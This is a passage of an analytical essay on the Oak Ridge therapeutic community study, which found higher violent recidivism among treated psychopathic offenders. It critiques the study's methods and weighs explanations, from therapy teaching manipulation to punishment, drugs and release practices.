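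The contrast is absent for general recidivism. The odds ratios are about 0.7 for psychopathic men and 0.6 for the others, so treated men in both groups reoffended a little less than untreated men, with a negligible difference between the groups. So many psychopathic men reoffended that the programme could hardly have raised their rate, though it could have lowered it. Anyone explaining the result has to say why it concerns violence in particular.

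Rice and colleagues would have missed all of this if they had not measured psychopathy. Overall, about 38% of the treated men and 43% of the untreated men were violent again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would probably have concluded that a decade of intensive therapy had done very little.

### What the matching missed

The researchers didn't decide who was treated. According to Morgan, the men who later sued had come to Oak Ridge on warrants from courts, prisons and reformatories, after being found not guilty by reason of insanity, or because doctors had committed them under Ontario's Mental Health Act. The untreated men had mostly been convicted in the ordinary way. So in many cases, someone had judged one man ill and another, with a similar crime and record, responsible for what he had done. That person had information that isn't in the matching variables.

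Reidy and colleagues report some of the resulting differences. The treated men were more likely to have been diagnosed with schizophrenia, to have had a sexual motive for the index offence, and to have been involved with alcohol when they committed it. A man who attacked someone during a psychotic episode may be fairly safe once his illness is under control, with or without group therapy. If such men were common among the treated patients who were not psychopathic, those patients would have looked better than the former prisoners even if the therapy was useless. But a sexual motive might predict more violence, and if it was especially common among the treated psychopathic men, it would have made them look worse. Settling this would require knowing how common each characteristic was in all four groups, because a difference between treated and untreated men overall could be concentrated among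 either the psychopathic or the non-psychopathic men.

Another limitation is that the researchers matched the men before dividing them by PCL-R score. A psychopathic patient's counterpart might have scored 12 and been placed in the nonpsychopathic group. So the treated and untreated psychopathic men, whose comparison made the study famous, weren't matched with each other the way the full groups were.

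This matters because the researchers' own work suggests that men with the same criminal history can differ in how dangerous they are. *Psychopathy and violent recidivism* (Harris, Rice and Cormier, 1991) followed 169 men released from the hospital and found that PCL-R scores improved on predictions based on criminal history. The scores alone did at least as well as any combination of childhood history, adult history, offence and behaviour in the institution. If, for example, the treated psychopathic men averaged 31 on the checklist and the untreated ones averaged 27, we would expect the treated men to be more violent even if the programme had no effect. Classing everyone above the cutoff as "psychopathic" hides such differences. An analysis that used each man's actual score would have dealt with part of the problem, and would also have shown whether the harm grew steadily with the score or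 appeared only at the top.

Release also worked differently for the two groups. Prisoners left when their sentences ended or a parole board released them. Patients held after an insanity verdict had no sentence, and left when officials thought they were ready. If psychopathic men were better at pretending to have changed, the hospital may have released some dangerous men it would otherwise have kept, and the treated psychopathic group would contain more of them. That would be a real harm of running a hospital this way, but it would come from officials misjudging the men, not from therapy making them more violent.

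Finally, most of the untreated men had been in prison. The study found that psychopathic men who went through Oak Ridge were violent more often than those who went through prison, but it doesn't show how they would have fared with no intervention at all. This is the right comparison for deciding where to send an offender, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the therapy itself did damage, because prison has effects of its own.

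### Scores taken from old files

A PCL-R score depends on how much the rater knows. Men who lived in the unit for several years presumably left thicker files, with notes on their lies, fights and dealings with other patients, than men who came only for an assessment. If so, the researchers could score the treated men more accurately than the untreated ones.

Less accurate scores for the untreated men could produce something like the published pattern even if the programme had no effect on anyone. Scoring errors would put some dangerous untreated men in the less dangerous group and some less dangerous men in the other, so the two groups would look more alike than the accurately scored treated groups. The rates are much further apart among the treated men (77% and 22%) than among the untreated men (55% and 39%).

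Thin files might well account for some of the contrast, but it's hard to believe that they account for all of it, because they would have to be very bad. Suppose that truly psychopathic men have a 77% chance of violence and other men a 22% chance, whatever treatment they get, and that the researchers classified every treated man correctly. To match the rates for the untreated men, we would have to assume that only 60% of those labelled psychopathic really were, and that about 31% of those labelled not psychopathic were too. We would also have to assume that about 39% of the untreated men were psychopathic, compared with 30% of the treated men.

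If the raters used notes in the files from a man's time in the programme, his psychopathy score partly reflects how he reacted to the treatment. A man whom the programme made more hostile could have scored higher as a result and ended up in the psychopathic group. Scoring the men only on what was in their files before treatment would avoid this problem.

### Behaviour inside the unit

The 1992 evaluation also covered how the men behaved during treatment. According to Skeem and colleagues, Oak Ridge sent psychopathic patients to the disciplinary programme more often than other patients, and more often wrote them up and put them in seclusion for disruptive or violent behaviour. Men with more of these sanctions were more likely to reoffend later.

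Skeem and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have checked whether the programme's effect on reoffending remains after accounting for these sanctions. They suspect that men in seclusion or the disciplinary programme may have received less treatment. If so, the psychopathic men did badly partly because they missed the therapy, which is nearly the opposite of the usual interpretation.

Adjusting for the sanctions would be difficult. The untreated men were in prison, where different staff enforced different rules, so there is no comparable count of sanctions for them. And if the programme itself made some men more disruptive, adjusting for that disruption would hide part of the harm the researchers were looking for. A more informative check would be whether the treated psychopathic men who were hardly ever punished were also violent more often than the untreated psychopathic men. If they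 were, missed therapy would be a poor explanation for the difference.

Harris, Rice and Cormier wrote about the programme again in 1994. In the passages Skeem and colleagues quote, they mainly add detail about the treatment. With psychopathic patients, they explain, the drugs were meant to break through a man's smooth talk and hostility and leave him "chemically cooled out and dependent", so that the other patients could reach him.

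This complicates the claim of moderation. If staff gave psychopathic patients drugs for a purpose that didn't apply to the others, and also punished them more, the two groups didn't get the same treatment. Some of the difference in their later violence could then come from what Oak Ridge did to them rather than how they responded to it. The evaluation counted a man as treated if he had spent two years in the therapeutic community, whether he had taken LSD ten times or never, so its main results can't separate the two explanations.

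The 1991 paper also reports that 77% of psychopathic men were violent again, but it isn't independent support either. Both studies used men from the same hospital, funding from the same grant and data collected by the same people. Most of the 1991 paper's 169 men were probably among the 176 in the 1992 evaluation. The 1991 paper is evidence that high scorers from Oak Ridge were dangerous, but it had no untreated group, so it can't show that the programme made them dangerous.

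Larsen goes further and calls the 1992 evaluation a compromised study, because the treatment was so abusive that a court later found against the doctors. He thinks the evaluators should have retracted or at least re-examined it once the abuse became public. Retraction seems too strong, because the abuse doesn't make the counts of new offences wrong, and an evaluation of a harmful programme should show harm. But the abuse does limit what we can learn from the result about ordinary therapy, which doesn't involve strapping patients down or inducing delirium.

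Larsen also points out that the sample was small and unusual and that no one has reproduced the harmful effect. These objections are harder to answer. Harris and Rice nevertheless relied on the finding again in a 2006 review, which argued that psychopaths have no deficit for therapy to fix.

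## The explanation that therapy taught manipulation

Rice and colleagues ended their 1992 paper with a guess about why the treated psychopathic men had been violent more often. They suggested that a programme meant to cultivate empathy might instead help such men "facilitate the manipulation and exploitation of others", and so lead to "novel ways to commit violent crime". Larsen, who quotes the passage, points out that this was speculation, but it is probably still the best-known explanation of the result.

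### What the men may have learned

Harris and Rice gave more detail in a 2006 review, quoted in *Notes on Psychopathy*, a collection of research excerpts. They supposed that all the patients at Oak Ridge learned much the same things: more about other people's feelings, and how to see a situation from someone else's side, talk about emotions, behave in company and wait for what they wanted. These skills can help a man who cares about others stay out of fights, but a man who doesn't could use them to pick a victim, win her trust or persuade a parole board that he has changed.

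The design of the unit makes this explanation easier to believe. Patients practised on one another all day, and a man who sounded insightful could gain power over the others and improve his chances of release. Harris and Rice report that psychopathic patients, despite their disciplinary trouble, were just as likely as the others to reach positions of trust and to get early recommendations for release. This is the best evidence from Oak Ridge that these men could fool others, but it doesn't show that the therapy taught them how, since they may have arrived with the ability.

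Hare popularised the idea in *Can Anything Be Done?*, the treatment chapter of *Without Conscience*. He wrote that most therapy gives psychopaths little more than fresh excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability", and quoted one who compared the programmes to a finishing school that teaches you "how to put the squeeze on people". Hare also describes a prisoner who talked over everyone in his therapy group, yet his psychiatrist and psychologist both recorded good progress. Two years later the prisoner boasted to one of Hare's graduate students about how thoroughly he had conned them.

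Hare is making two claims here, and they need different evidence. A man needs only the right vocabulary to convince a psychologist that he has reformed, and he could pick that up in a few weeks of group therapy. That might get a dangerous man released early, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous. For therapy to make him more violent, he would have to learn something there that helps him harm people after his release. Hare's stories are about men learning to seem reformed, while Rice and colleagues were trying to explain why treated men became more violent.

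The skills explanation is also in some tension with Harris and Rice's own view of psychopathy. In 2006 they described it as an "evolutionarily viable life strategy" of lying, cheating and manipulating, not a deficit. If these men are already specialists in manipulation, it is less obvious what untrained fellow patients could teach them. Seto and Quinsey, whose chapter is excerpted in the same collection, say that psychopaths understand other people's mental states but have no feelings for them: "they know but they do not care". They cite, among other evidence, a study of 59 male prisoners in which PCL-R scores did not correlate with errors in recognising facial expressions. In a companion study, prisoners with higher scores put on more intense fearful faces when researchers asked them to pose.

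The explanation could still hold if psychopathic men can read people but don't often do it. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* describes a Yale study which found that psychopaths don't automatically register what people around them are thinking, though they can work it out when they have a reason to. Years of compulsory practice might turn that occasional effort into a habit. This would be a smaller change than learning to read people from scratch, and nobody has shown that it happened at Oak Ridge.

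The skills explanation doesn't depend on the evolutionary theory. It requires only that psychopathic men start with little concern for others and that therapy improves their skills without increasing their concern.

### A model of skill without concern

A small model makes the logic exact. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and none of these researchers proposed it. Suppose a person is deciding whether to exploit somebody, and does so when

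qG − (1 − q)L − wH > 0

Here q is the chance that he succeeds without getting caught, which rises with his skill at reading people. G is what he gains if he succeeds, L is the penalty if he fails, and H is the harm to the victim. His concern for others is w, the weight he gives to that harm, from 0 for a man who doesn't care at all to 1 for a man who minds it as much as if it happened to him.

The table shows the value of the left-hand side when G, L and H are all 10. He exploits when that value is positive.

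| | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern (w = 0) | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Some concern (w = 0.5) | −7 | −3 | +1 |

When q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the man without concern starts to exploit, and the other man's decision doesn't change. With these numbers, a person exploits when q is greater than (1 + w)/2, which is 0.5 for the first man and 0.75 for the second. So concern raises the level of skill at which a man starts to exploit, but a man with concern can still do so if he is skilled enough.

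Skill alone can't explain the whole Oak Ridge result. In the model, raising q never makes anyone exploit less, yet the treated men who were not psychopathic were violent less often than their untreated counterparts. Therapy must also have increased concern in men who already had some. A man with w = 0.1 and q = 0.6 exploits because the sum is +1. If therapy raises his q to 0.8 and his w to 0.7, the sum falls to −1 and he stops, although his skill has increased as much as the first man's did. The programme's founders hoped therapy would have this effect on everyone.

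The model leaves out that better skills could also help a man get what he wants honestly, by keeping a job or settling a quarrel. Someone who thinks a psychopath's concern for others can't be changed might still try to make honest behaviour more rewarding. Hare's later work goes in roughly this direction. He says in *Psychopathy Treatment Program* that the guidelines he wrote with Steve Wong teach offenders to manage their own behaviour and live with less violence, and don't try to change their personalities. Crime Library quotes him complaining that administrators took the evidence of harm as a reason to treat no psychopaths at all, when he thought the problem was that programmes were designed for the average offender.

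In the model, recorded offences are the failed attempts to exploit people. Suppose G is 20 instead of 10, so that a man without concern exploits people whether his q is 0.4 or 0.6. If his q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, his recorded offences fall from 60 to 40 in every hundred attempts. Therapy that taught manipulation would therefore increase recorded offences only if men who would otherwise have held back began offending, and their recorded offences outnumbered those that the other men avoided through greater skill.

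*Notes on Psychopathy* excerpts a chapter by Porter and Woodworth that describes a study of 29 psychopaths living in the community, 16 with criminal convictions and 13 without. The two groups admitted to similar amounts of crime, including violence, but those without convictions did better on tests of planning and decision-making. If Oak Ridge had made its psychopathic patients cleverer criminals, some of them should have been missing from the police files.

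### Courses in English prisons

Supporters of the skills explanation often cite Hare, Clark, Grann and Thornton (2000), the other controlled study that Skeem and colleagues found in their 2002 survey. It followed 278 men from seven English prisons for two years after release. Some had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. The average PCL-R score was 17.

The effect of the courses did not vary with total PCL-R score. The researchers then divided the men by Factor 1 alone, which covers manipulative and callous traits, and found that 86% of treated high scorers were reconvicted, compared with 59% of untreated high scorers. Hare and colleagues suggested that such men learn from treatment to exploit others more effectively.

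The same pattern turned up for the prisons' educational and vocational courses, which counts against the idea that therapy taught manipulation. High scorers who took these courses were reconvicted more often than high scorers who didn't. Low scorers who took them did better, according to a book by Blair and colleagues excerpted in *Notes on Psychopathy*. Skeem and colleagues object that a vocational course is an unlikely place to learn how to manipulate people. Hare had written in 1993 that prisoners like courses in psychology, sociology and criminology because they supply buzzwords, which might explain the result for those courses but not for vocational ones.

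When very different courses go with the same result, the likelier cause is who signs up. The prisoners weren't assigned at random. A calculating man has a reason to enrol in anything that will look good to a parole board, so the high scorers who enrolled may have been the most calculating, who would have reoffended more than other high scorers even without the courses. Selection could also explain the improvement among low scorers, if those who enrolled were the ones trying to stop offending.

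The size of the gap is suspicious too. A short prison course was associated with a 27-point increase in reconviction, larger than the 22-point gap in violence after two or more years at Oak Ridge. The outcomes also differed, since reconviction in general rose in England but only violence rose at Oak Ridge. The English pattern resembles the Oak Ridge one only in that men with psychopathic traits did worse after a programme, although Harris and Rice describe the two as similar. Hare and colleagues also found the effect only after the total score had shown none, and dividing the sample a second way makes a chance finding more likely.

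### Good behaviour in therapy as a bad sign

The other study that people cite, *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism* (Seto and Barbaree, 1999), used data on 283 sex offenders in a prison programme in Ontario. The programme taught relapse prevention, in which a man learns to recognise and avoid the thoughts and situations that lead up to his offences. Seto and Barbaree expected men who behaved well in treatment to do better afterwards. They measured treatment behaviour by conduct in the sessions, the quality of homework, and therapists' ratings of motivation and change.

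Seto and Barbaree split the men at the median on the PCL-R and again at the median on treatment behaviour, making four groups. Skeem and colleagues report that the men who scored high on both were more than five times as likely to commit a serious new offence as the other three groups combined, though the later follow-up puts the figure at almost four. Seto and Barbaree thought the more psychopathic men had manipulated their therapists during treatment and their victims after it. In 2006 Harris and Rice called the result especially notable because the programme, unlike the one at Oak Ridge, was structured and used methods that suit most offenders.

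Even taken at face value, this is weak evidence that therapy teaches manipulation. Every man in the study had been treated, so there was no untreated comparison group. In terms of the model, the men who behaved well in front of a therapist could be those who already had a high q when they arrived. The "high" PCL-R group was also the upper half of the sample, so many of its members may not have met the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

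A later study of the same men did not reproduce the result. Barbaree (2005), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism*, followed them for longer and replaced the original reoffending data with more complete records from a national police database. Men with higher PCL-R scores still reoffended more, but behaviour in treatment no longer predicted reoffending, and men who combined high psychopathy with good behaviour were no longer especially dangerous. Barbaree found that the extra years didn't explain the change. The gaps between the groups shrank when he switched to the fuller records, which suggests that the 1999 data had missed more offences by the supposedly safer men.

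Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found something closer to the opposite. They followed 418 sex offenders for an average of five years. Among men with PCL-R scores of 25 or more, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner than the rest. This result wasn't solid either. It lost statistical significance when they left out the men who hadn't finished the programme, so dropouts seem to have been responsible for much of it.

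A more recent thesis, *Recidivism and treatment behaviour among high-risk/high-need sexual offenders with psychopathic traits*, followed 117 men from another Ontario programme for an average of nearly seven years. Men with high psychopathy scores who had behaved well in treatment did not reoffend significantly more than low scorers. With so few men in each of its four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a fourfold one.

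*Treatment of psychopathic offenders* (Olver, 2016) lists a 2005 evaluation by Looman and colleagues among the studies of reputable programmes that an influential 2010 review overlooked. Looman later wrote a wider survey with Abracen and Langton, *Treatment of Sexual Offenders with Psychopathic Traits* (2008), which concluded that most of the research doesn't support the popular belief that psychopaths fail to respond to treatment. Olver adds that the 2010 review used the 1999 version of Seto and Barbaree's study instead of the updates, so the study's striking finding was still being cited years after one of the two had withdrawn most of the support for it.

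A more modest version of Hare's warning about parole boards still holds. If Barbaree's fuller data are right, a therapist's opinion that a sex offender had worked hard and changed was almost no help in predicting whether he would offend again. Officials shouldn't release a man because of such an opinion, but they needn't treat it as a sign of danger.

### How much violence needs social skill

The main objection to the skills explanation is that a lot of violence takes no skill at reading people. A man who loses his temper in a bar and hits someone with a bottle isn't using empathy. Researchers call violence instrumental when it serves a further goal, such as money or sex, and reactive when it is an outburst of anger or a response to provocation. Psychopaths are more likely than other violent men to use instrumental violence, but according to Porter and Woodworth, a 1987 study by Williamson,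 Hare and Wong found that most of the violent acts by psychopaths in its sample were not instrumental.

Instrumental violence doesn't always need social skill either. Someone who robs a shop with a gun has a clear goal but doesn't need to understand the shopkeeper's feelings. The offences that therapy might plausibly teach are those in which the offender first has to win trust, such as befriending a victim to get her alone or keeping a frightened partner from leaving. Sexual offences often fit this description, so sex offenders are the natural group in which to look for the effect, but it has not held up among them.

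Suppose the therapy caused the entire gap at Oak Ridge, which is 22 of the 77 percentage points. Then about two in seven of the treated psychopathic men who were violent were violent because of it. Even if most violence by psychopaths is impulsive, the rest could be common enough to account for those men. The explanation is therefore possible, but it requires nearly all of the extra violence to be of the kind that depends on skill, and the therapy to have left impulsive violence about as common as before.

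Harris and Rice also think the patients learned to delay gratification, which makes this explanation even harder to support. If the patients did, the treated psychopathic men should have lost control less often and committed fewer impulsive assaults than the untreated ones. The increase in calculated violence would then have to be larger than the 22-point gap to offset that drop.

A better manipulator also has less need to be violent. Porter and Woodworth suggest that intelligent psychopaths may rely on conning people, while less intelligent ones use force because they can't talk their way to what they want. They cite two studies by Heilbrun. In one, of 168 male prisoners, the less intelligent psychopaths were more likely than the more intelligent ones to have a history of impulsive violence. In the other, of 225 offenders, the most dangerous men were psychopathic, had low IQs, had been violent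 before and were socially withdrawn, a profile that doesn't fit a charming manipulator. Both studies measured intelligence rather than social skill, and both were done in prisons, where the most intelligent offenders may be missing. Still, if therapy made psychopathic men more persuasive, we would expect more fraud and less assault, but the Oak Ridge study found more violence.

The skills explanation could still be right if persuasion creates more opportunities for violence than it helps a man avoid. For example, a con man might move in with a lonely woman and beat her when she finds him out. The assault would be impulsive, but he would have had access to her because of his skill. Researchers would therefore need to know how the offender came to be with the victim, as well as whether the offence was instrumental or reactive.

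### Evidence that would show the mechanism

The most direct test would compare the violent offences of treated and untreated psychopathic men. A researcher who didn't know which group each man came from would read the police report for each offence and record whether he had planned the attack, whether he had gained the victim's trust beforehand, and whether he had lied to get access. If therapy taught manipulation, the treated men's extra violence should consist mostly of offences that involved deceit. An excess of sudden fights with strangers would point to some other effect of the programme.

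Another test would measure how well men read emotions and how convincingly they lie, before and after treatment, and then check whether those who improved most went on to offend most. The Oak Ridge evaluation couldn't include this test because it was done from old files, long after the programme had ended. It would also help to know how much time each patient spent in group discussion, in the disciplinary programme and on drugs, since only the discussion would plausibly teach anyone to read people.

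Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons for Oak Ridge. Larsen argues that the 1992 data lack the necessary detail about each man's psychology and treatment. If the original files survive, they may describe some of the offences well enough for the first test. But there are only about ten extra violent men to explain, so the reports would have to be very clear to settle the matter.

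The English prison study might be easier to extend, because reconviction records normally name the offence. If the skills explanation is right, high scorers who took the social skills course should have later committed more fraud and other crimes of deceit than high scorers who took a vocational course. If both groups were reconvicted of the same mixture of offences, it would be hard to argue that either course had taught them anything about people.

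## Other explanations for the higher violence

Besides discussing their feelings, patients at Oak Ridge took drugs that made them delirious, spent weeks in a punishment programme and held power over one another. Many left when officials thought them ready, not when a sentence ended. Any of this could have affected how violent they were later. But an explanation also has to account for the patients in the same unit who were not psychopathic, 22% of whom were violent again, compared with 39% of similar untreated men.

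### Anger at the treatment

The simplest alternative is that the programme was abusive and the men came out angrier. James Motherall, a former patient whom Larsen describes as psychopathic, gave this explanation in a 2016 interview. He left Oak Ridge in August 1976 after nearly three years. He said he hated the staff, couldn't function on the street and "had lost any ability to get hold of that anger". In 1977 a court jailed him for choking a neighbour. He assaulted another woman in 1979, and in 1985 a court convicted him of trying to kill a customer in the store where he worked.

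Motherall's offences before Oak Ridge, which Morgan sets out, look much like his later ones. He recalled "intense rage" from an abusive childhood, and between 1967 and 1972 he carried out at least seven attacks on women and girls, several by choking. Oak Ridge may have made him angrier, but his offences don't show it. Any damage it did to his self-control may not have been permanent. He credited later treatment in a Manitoba penitentiary with teaching him to manage his moods, and he committed no further violent offence after leaving it in 2003, when he was in his fifties.

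The lawsuit produced many findings of lasting harm, but they are weaker evidence about violence than they seem. One plaintiff, Shauna Taylor, had praised the programmes enthusiastically before saying that they had damaged her. Morgan decided that her changing opinions didn't matter, because the question was whether the programmes had objectively harmed her. Cayley objects that a judge can't see more clearly than she can what caused what in such a troubled life. This objection is fair when the question is violence, because a judge can establish what the staff did to a man and how he reacted that week, but not how the next twenty years of his life would have gone elsewhere.

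The bigger difficulty with blaming abuse is that it should have harmed the other patients too. Leeford Miller, whom Barker had diagnosed with schizophrenia, went through the milder version of MAPP, the disciplinary programme. Morgan found that it left him with nightmares, anxiety and, years later, trouble controlling his anger. A defence psychiatrist attributed these problems to Miller's personality. If Morgan is right and many patients reacted as Miller did, the non-psychopathic men should have become more violent, but they became less violent. Abuse can therefore explain the results only if psychopathic patients suffered more of it or reacted worse to it, or if the other patients got some benefit that outweighed it.

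### Lasting effects of the drugs

The drugs made some men violent while they were taking them. Barker and Buck (1977), in *LSD in a Coercive Milieu Therapy Program*, described giving LSD to 30 patients, of whom they considered 18 psychopathic. Six of those 18 grabbed, punched or kicked someone during a session, and none of the other 12 did. But the 1992 evaluation counted violence for about a decade after release, so the drugs could explain its results only if they changed the men for years.

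Barker and Buck saw no sign of this. All 30 patients said they had benefited greatly, while staff and fellow patients noticed no change for better or worse. About a third of the men who had left the hospital got into further trouble, whereas 44% of even the treated non-psychopathic men in the evaluation reoffended. This is only mildly reassuring, because Barker was judging his own programme, the patients had volunteered, and the article doesn't define "trouble" or give the length of follow-up.

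The trial's most dramatic evidence for a lasting effect was the case of Michael Pinet. He arrived in March 1971, aged 17, with only minor convictions. Over the next nine months Barker prescribed him Amytal, methedrine, scopolamine and LSD, among other drugs, and in July nurses described him as nearly catatonic. About a month after leaving in February 1972 he raped a woman, and in 1976 he shot dead four members of his wife's family. Bradford, the plaintiffs' psychiatrist, testified that the violence was completely out of character and that the 1971 treatments were responsible. Bourget, an expert for the defence, pointed out that staff knew of his homicidal tendencies when he arrived. He had reported urges to kill since the age of 12, and a psychiatrist who saw him days before his admission thought him "quite capable of committing murder". Morgan agreed with Bradford, but the Court of Appeal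 later rejected this finding as a clear error.

The drug explanation also fits poorly with the results for the other patients. If psychotic episodes make recovery from schizophrenia harder, as Bradford said, the men with schizophrenia should have done worst. The treated group had more of these men than the untreated group, yet its non-psychopathic members did better than the untreated ones.

The drug explanation could still hold if psychopathic patients took more of the drugs than other patients did. The hospital kept drug records, at least for the men who sued. Motherall's show ten courses or single doses in eighteen months. A researcher could check whether the psychopathic men who were given the most courses and doses were also the most violent. It might also help to compare earlier patients with those who arrived after September 1978, who went through MAPP without the drugs.

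### Defences broken and not rebuilt

Morgan complained that the doctors broke men down without building them back up, which suggests another explanation for the violence. Perhaps a man's guardedness had kept his anger in check, and the programme removed that guardedness before releasing him.

The evidence about Motherall is mixed. In the interview he said he was a broken man when he left. But when lawyers questioned him before the trial, he said patients' defences "got harder" in the Capsule, because seven violent men weren't going to explore their darkest thoughts together in a locked room. The hospital's notes from September 1974, during his seven-week course of drugs, describe something closer to what Barker wanted. They record that Motherall cried and became confused after talking about a girl he had attacked, and that a few hours later he was calm and able to discuss it with his group.

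This explanation can account for the other patients if Barker's theory was right about them. Opening up would have healed the men who could form attachments, while the psychopathic men, whom Barker most hoped to help, would have got worse because they lost their defences and formed no attachments to replace them.

The problem with this explanation is that the men's defences presumably recovered. Barker thought the anxiety after a drug session lasted two months at most, and nobody has shown that the psychopathic men still had unusually weak defences years later, when many of them committed their offences.

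### Power over other patients

The unit also gave some violent men authority. In February 1978 Pinet threatened to kill patients and staff, who put him in restraints. At about the same time he sat on a committee that linked patients with staff, and he testified that he could recommend punishments and drugs for other men. Miller, by contrast, was an anxious patient under the control of aggressive MAPP teachers.

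A man who spends years deciding what happens to others may come to expect obedience, and may turn violent when a girlfriend or a stranger refuses him. Unlike the skills explanation, this one doesn't require him to get better at reading people, only to feel more entitled to get his way.

But it is hard to sort the patients into those who dominated and those who submitted. Cayley complains that the plaintiffs' side called the same men psychopaths when they had power and vulnerable when others had power over them. Harris and Rice reported that psychopathic patients were about as likely as others to reach positions of trust, although Tate remembered them doing most of the teaching. If Harris and Rice are right, power can explain the result only if it affected psychopathic men differently than it affected the others. Harris and Rice could apparently tell who had held these positions, so researchers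 should be able to check whether the psychopathic patients who held one were more violent after release than those who never did.

The men may also have picked up attitudes from the other violent offenders they spent years in close contact with. But nearly all the comparison men went to prison, where the other inmates were hardly a better influence. For peer influence to explain the higher violence, Oak Ridge would have to have been a worse influence than prison, perhaps because patients couldn't avoid each other. Neither power nor peer influence explains why the other patients improved, even though they were often the ones being bullied.

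### Self-esteem and anxiety

Treatment that raises self-esteem could help some men and make others more dangerous. A frightened or ashamed man may find it easier to stay calm and hold down a job once he has some confidence, while a man who already thinks highly of himself may become less willing to tolerate an insult. Lower anxiety could also make a psychopathic man more dangerous, if fear of the consequences is the main thing that stops him from hurting people.

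Fear of the consequences does seem to restrain some psychopathic offenders. Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths* describes a 2003 doctoral thesis by the New Zealand psychologist Nick Wilson, who interviewed 14 psychopathic men who had stayed out of prison for five years. They still thought about committing serious crimes, and two admitted manipulating younger men into committing crimes for them. They held back mainly because they wanted to avoid the indignities of prison.

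There is little sign that Oak Ridge made anyone less afraid. According to Skeem and colleagues, one purpose of the drugs was to increase psychopathic patients' anxiety, and Motherall's notes record depression and mood swings after LSD. There is slightly more evidence that the program raised self-esteem. Barker and Buck's 30 patients all believed that they had gained important insights, though nobody around them could see any difference. The patients may have had an inflated view of themselves, or they may have claimed insights because the staff controlled their release. The evaluators couldn't test the fear or self-esteem explanation from old files.

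### Punishment inside the unit

Devon Polaschek, a psychologist who studies treatment for violent prisoners in New Zealand, attributes the higher violence to punishment. Polaschek told Science News that psychopathic prisoners become far more aggressive than other prisoners when somebody criticises or punishes them. Psychopathic patients at Oak Ridge received more punishments than other patients, and Polaschek thinks each one made them more hostile.

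Differences in punishment could explain why the two groups fared differently, which the general complaint about abuse does not. Patients who were not psychopathic broke fewer rules, so they were punished less and had more time for whatever was useful in the programme. If they also reacted less badly to punishment, it would have done them less harm.

Men with more disciplinary sanctions were more likely to reoffend, which fits the idea that punishment made them more hostile. But a man who hits people in hospital will probably hit people outside it too, so we would expect that pattern even if the punishments had no effect. A better test would use the dates when each man entered and left MAPP, which the hospital recorded. Pinet, for instance, was there from 7 to 24 April 1978 and again from 10 to 29 July 1980. If punishment made men more hostile, their fights and threats should have increased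 after each stay, compared with men whose similar misbehaviour the staff had let pass.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that the punished men missed too much therapy. This could explain why the psychopathic patients failed to improve, but not why they did worse than untreated psychopathic offenders. Men who missed therapy should have been violent again at about the untreated rate of 55%, but the rate among the treated psychopathic patients was 77%.

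Prisons also punish people, and the untreated psychopathic men had presumably broken rules there. Polaschek's explanation therefore requires Oak Ridge's punishments to have been more frequent or worse than those in prison. That is plausible given what patients had to do to get out of MAPP, but nobody has counted the punishments.

### Release and supervision

The programme may not have changed the men at all. Hecht, Latzman and Lilienfeld point out in *The Psychological Treatment of Psychopathy* that offenders often end up in a treatment group because of their behaviour or which staff are available, so treated and untreated men may differ from the start. At Oak Ridge, the two groups also left in different ways.

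The hospital could keep a man until it thought he was ready for release. That might explain the improvement among the other patients, since staff can probably judge fairly well whether a man's delusions are under control.

This explanation is harder to apply to the psychopathic men. If staff couldn't tell which of them were still dangerous, they would have released a roughly average group, as a prison does because it eventually releases nearly everyone. The treated men would do worse only if the hospital tended to release the more dangerous ones, for example because the best liars were also the most violent. Some dangerous men also got out without fooling anybody. Staff wanted to move Pinet to a less secure hospital in 1972, but he insisted on going free and signed a statement that he was leaving against medical advice.

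Motherall's history shows how supervision could distort the figures. Only two of his seven or more attacks before Oak Ridge led to a conviction. When he left, he had to live with a relative and report to a parole officer. Within three months he was back at Oak Ridge on a weapons charge, but a court acquitted him. After that, several of his attacks led to convictions. Part of this change may be that the police now knew who he was, so counting only convictions could exaggerate how much more violent Oak Ridge made him. But closer supervision makes the other treated men's improvement harder to explain.

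### What one study can support

Larsen is less concerned with which of these explanations is right than with the conclusion clinicians drew from the study. Following a 2013 review by Polaschek and Daly, he argues that some treatments can harm almost any kind of patient. Even if Oak Ridge harmed psychopathic men, a single compromised study can't show that ordinary therapy does. He cites two earlier reviews. Salekin surveyed 42 treatment studies in 2002, found harm only in the Oak Ridge one, and suspected that the particular programme was the cause. In 2004, D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy examined 24 studies and concluded that most were too poorly designed to show whether treatment makes psychopathic people worse.

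He is right about the general claim, but Rice and colleagues can still reply that two groups of men in the same unit had different outcomes. Discrediting the programme doesn't explain why one group did worse than men sent to prison and the other did better.

The evaluators' position in 1992 was also closer to Larsen's than the later controversy suggests. Skeem and colleagues note that Rice and colleagues considered this kind of therapeutic community inappropriate for psychopathic patients, which is a judgement about the programme. In 2006, Harris and Rice instead attributed the result to what psychopaths are like, and Larsen's criticism is much more damaging to that view. The contrast inside the study does need an explanation, but it could be that psychopathic men received more punishment, or that the hospital misjudged which of them to release.

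### Comparing the explanations

The table compares each explanation, including the idea that therapy taught manipulation, with four observations. The third observation is the weakest test because the psychopathic men's overall rate had almost no room to rise.

| Explanation | Psychopathic men were violent more often | Other men were violent less often | Violence rose but overall reoffending didn't | Men with more sanctions reoffended more |
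|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy taught manipulation | Yes | Only if it also increased their concern for others | Poorly, since we would expect more fraud | No |
| Anger at abuse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the punished men were angriest |
| Lasting drug effects | Only if they lasted for years | No | Possibly | No |
| Defences not rebuilt | Only if they stayed down for years | Only if opening up healed them | Possibly | No |
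| Power and bad company | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Higher self-esteem or lower anxiety | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Hostility caused by punishment | Yes | Partly, if therapy helped those who escaped punishment | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy missed during punishment | No | Yes, if therapy worked | No | Yes |
| Release and supervision | Only if staff released or watched the more dangerous men | Yes, through release | Partly | Yes, since unruly men were riskier anyway |

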